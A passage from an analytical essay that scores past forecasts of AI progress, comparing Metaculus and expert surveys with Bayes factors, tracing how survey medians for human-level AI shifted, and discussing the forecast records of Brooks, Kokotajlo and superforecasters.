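We can use the first two rows to work out a Bayes factor. Suppose that both forecasts date from the end of 2024 and that each assumes a constant yearly hazard. A 26.5% chance before 2030 implies a hazard of about 6% a year. That also gives a median at the start of 2036 and a 60% chance by 2040, which match the published Metaculus median and, as it happens, the expert panel, so the assumption fits well. A median of 2054 implies a hazard of about 2.3%. The probabilities for arrival in 2026 are then

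Metaculus: 0.94 × 0.06 = 5.6%

AI researchers: 0.977 × 0.023 = 2.2%

The Bayes factor is 5.6/2.2, or about 2.5 in favour of Metaculus. On Kass and Raftery's scale, that is "not worth more than a bare mention". The factor is small, even though the researchers' median was 28 years out, because both groups gave the event a low chance.

The researchers' 2.2% is probably too high, because the survey's median doesn't show how much probability they put on the early years. In 2016, researchers who gave the theorem task even odds within 50 years gave it only a 10% chance in the first ten, and those who stated probabilities gave it 5%. A constant hazard would give 13%. If the 2024 respondents' probabilities rose as slowly at first, the factor would increase to between 3 and 6.5. Multiplying it by another factor for the Riemann hypothesis would be a mistake, because the same advance in AI solved both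 problems within three months.

The calculation uses September 2026 as the date for every forecaster, although their questions have different criteria. The Metaculus question requires an AI that works independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, so it hasn't resolved yet. The expert panel's question accepts a proof made with substantial help from AI, and Alpöge's proof easily qualifies.

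The event McLaughlin forecast happened nine months after his deadline. If the researchers' annual hazard was 2.3%, they gave a 98% chance that it would not happen in 2025, and McLaughlin gave 40%, so the Bayes factor for that year favors the researchers by about 2.4 to 1. Most people would say that he understood the situation better than they did, but the Bayes factor can't reflect this because he published no forecast for 2026.

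### Whether the errors change direction

The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s were too early, and many recent ones were too late. Both errors occurred in mathematics, on nearly the same question. The date Simon and Newell predicted for a new theorem was at least 28 years too early, and the date researchers predicted in 2024 for a harder one was 28 years too late. A forecaster who held the same optimistic view throughout would have been among the worst on machine mathematics in 1968 and among the best in 2026.

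A calculation shows how this distorts rankings for forecasts of human-level AI. Suppose that at the start of each decade an optimist gives a 50% chance of human-level AI within ten years and a sceptic gives 5%. Each decade that ends without it multiplies the odds in the sceptic's favour by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. After seven decades the sceptic leads by 89 to 1, which is strong evidence. If human-level AI then arrives in the eighth, the odds fall by a factor of ten, and the sceptic still leads by 9 to 1. The sceptic has the better record over eighty years, even though they were badly wrong about the decade that people most wanted to know about.

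The direction of the errors also depends on the subject. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said that his team was working to make sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence at 16. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Boys Who Cried AI counts both as missed. The researchers who answered the 2016 survey expected slower progress than actually happened in language and mathematics, and faster progress in robots and games. So a forecaster who is optimistic about everything will look good or bad depending on which questions the evaluator picks.

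The way people compile a list of forecasts can by itself make the errors lean too early or too late. Of the 23 people in Keenable's shorter list, 22 expected things too soon, but a list of missed deadlines will consist almost entirely of forecasts that were too early. Someone who said in 2024 that AI would need until 2054 has missed no deadline and would not appear on such a list. Jessicata found that the predictions about 2025 on her lists mostly overestimated AI, and noted that people who publish striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot. Todd, who started from surveys and forecasting panels, found that almost everyone had underestimated AI over nearly the same period.

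### AI Impacts' reasons for doubt, eleven years on

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives several reasons to doubt forecasts of human-level AI. AI seems to be a field where experts predict badly. Individual predictions differ by up to a century, so many must be wrong. Newer predictions look much like older ones, which suggests that new evidence isn't changing them. People who "predict AI" also often mean different things by it.

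Researchers still disagreed in the 2016 survey. Those who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74 years. Neither seniority nor number of citations explained who expected it sooner.

The claim that evidence doesn't move forecasts has held up less well. The table gives the median dates for human-level AI in successive surveys. The first survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), used a less demanding definition, a machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical person.

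| Survey | Even odds of human-level AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040 to 2050 | 27 to 38 |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date hardly moved from 2016 to 2022, unlike the dates for the individual tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that it then moved 13 years earlier in the first survey after ChatGPT came out, which had 2,778 respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when the 2019 survey returned to people who had answered in 2016, their date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although so few replied that this could be chance. If the later surveys are right, those people revised their forecast in the wrong direction three years before language models took off.

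AI Impacts also estimated the size of two biases. It expected public statements to be less than a decade more optimistic than surveys, and groups selected for optimism, such as people who chose to work on AI, to give medians about two decades too early. So far the mathematics forecasts contradict the second estimate. Adding twenty years to the 2024 survey's forecast of 2054 would have given 2074, which is wrong by 48 years instead of 28. Human-level AI is a different question, and none of the survey dates for it has arrived, but evaluators should not apply the correction to AI forecasts in general.

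Its overall verdict, that AI predictions are less reliable than many others but still somewhat informative, fits the 2016 survey fairly well.

### What makes a record more trustworthy

Grace and colleagues suggested in 2017 that experts might foresee progress in AI because, although single breakthroughs are unpredictable, long-run trends in computer hardware, solar power and several other technologies have been remarkably regular. Kurzweil's chess forecast extended a trend of this kind. Anyone can check each year whether a measured trend is still on course, so a forecast that extends one can fail visibly, unlike a forecast of "within a generation", which has no trend to check.

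Records with many intermediate checks deserve more trust for the same reason. In August 2021, before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay describing year by year what AI would look like up to 2026. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) reviews it with him. Readers could have compared the essay with events every January, which makes it much better evidence about his understanding of how AI develops than a single predicted date would be. But it covers only five years, and one big surprise in that period, the success of language models, helped nearly every prediction that depended on it.

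The roboticist Rodney Brooks has gone furthest in building a proper record of his forecasts. In 2008 he expected home robots to be doing household chores by the mid-2010s, according to *Overly optimistic AI claims* (2026). On January 1, 2018, he published a list of dated predictions about robots, AI, self-driving cars and space travel, and promised to score them every year for 32 years. Brooks (2026) reviews them again and explains that he won't count driverless taxis with a safety driver in a front seat.

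Brooks reports his failures openly, and all his predictions start from the same date. However, he wrote the questions and judges the results himself. He is a quarter of the way through the forecast period. By 2048 the record will contain three disjoint ten-year windows, more than almost anyone else in AI has, but Brooks notes that his dated predictions start to thin out around now, so the second and third windows will contain few results.

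Superforecasters have excellent short-range records, but Hadshar points out in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that nobody has yet tested them on forecasts decades ahead. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put "advanced AI", a system that passes a long Turing test and several other challenges, at 2060, and the median expert put it at 2046. The 90% ranges start in 2035 for the superforecasters and 2029 for the experts. If such a system appears in the early 2030s, it will fall inside the experts' range and outside the superforecasters', which would be one of the first real tests between them. If it doesn't appear by then, the two groups' ranges overlap for another sixty years.
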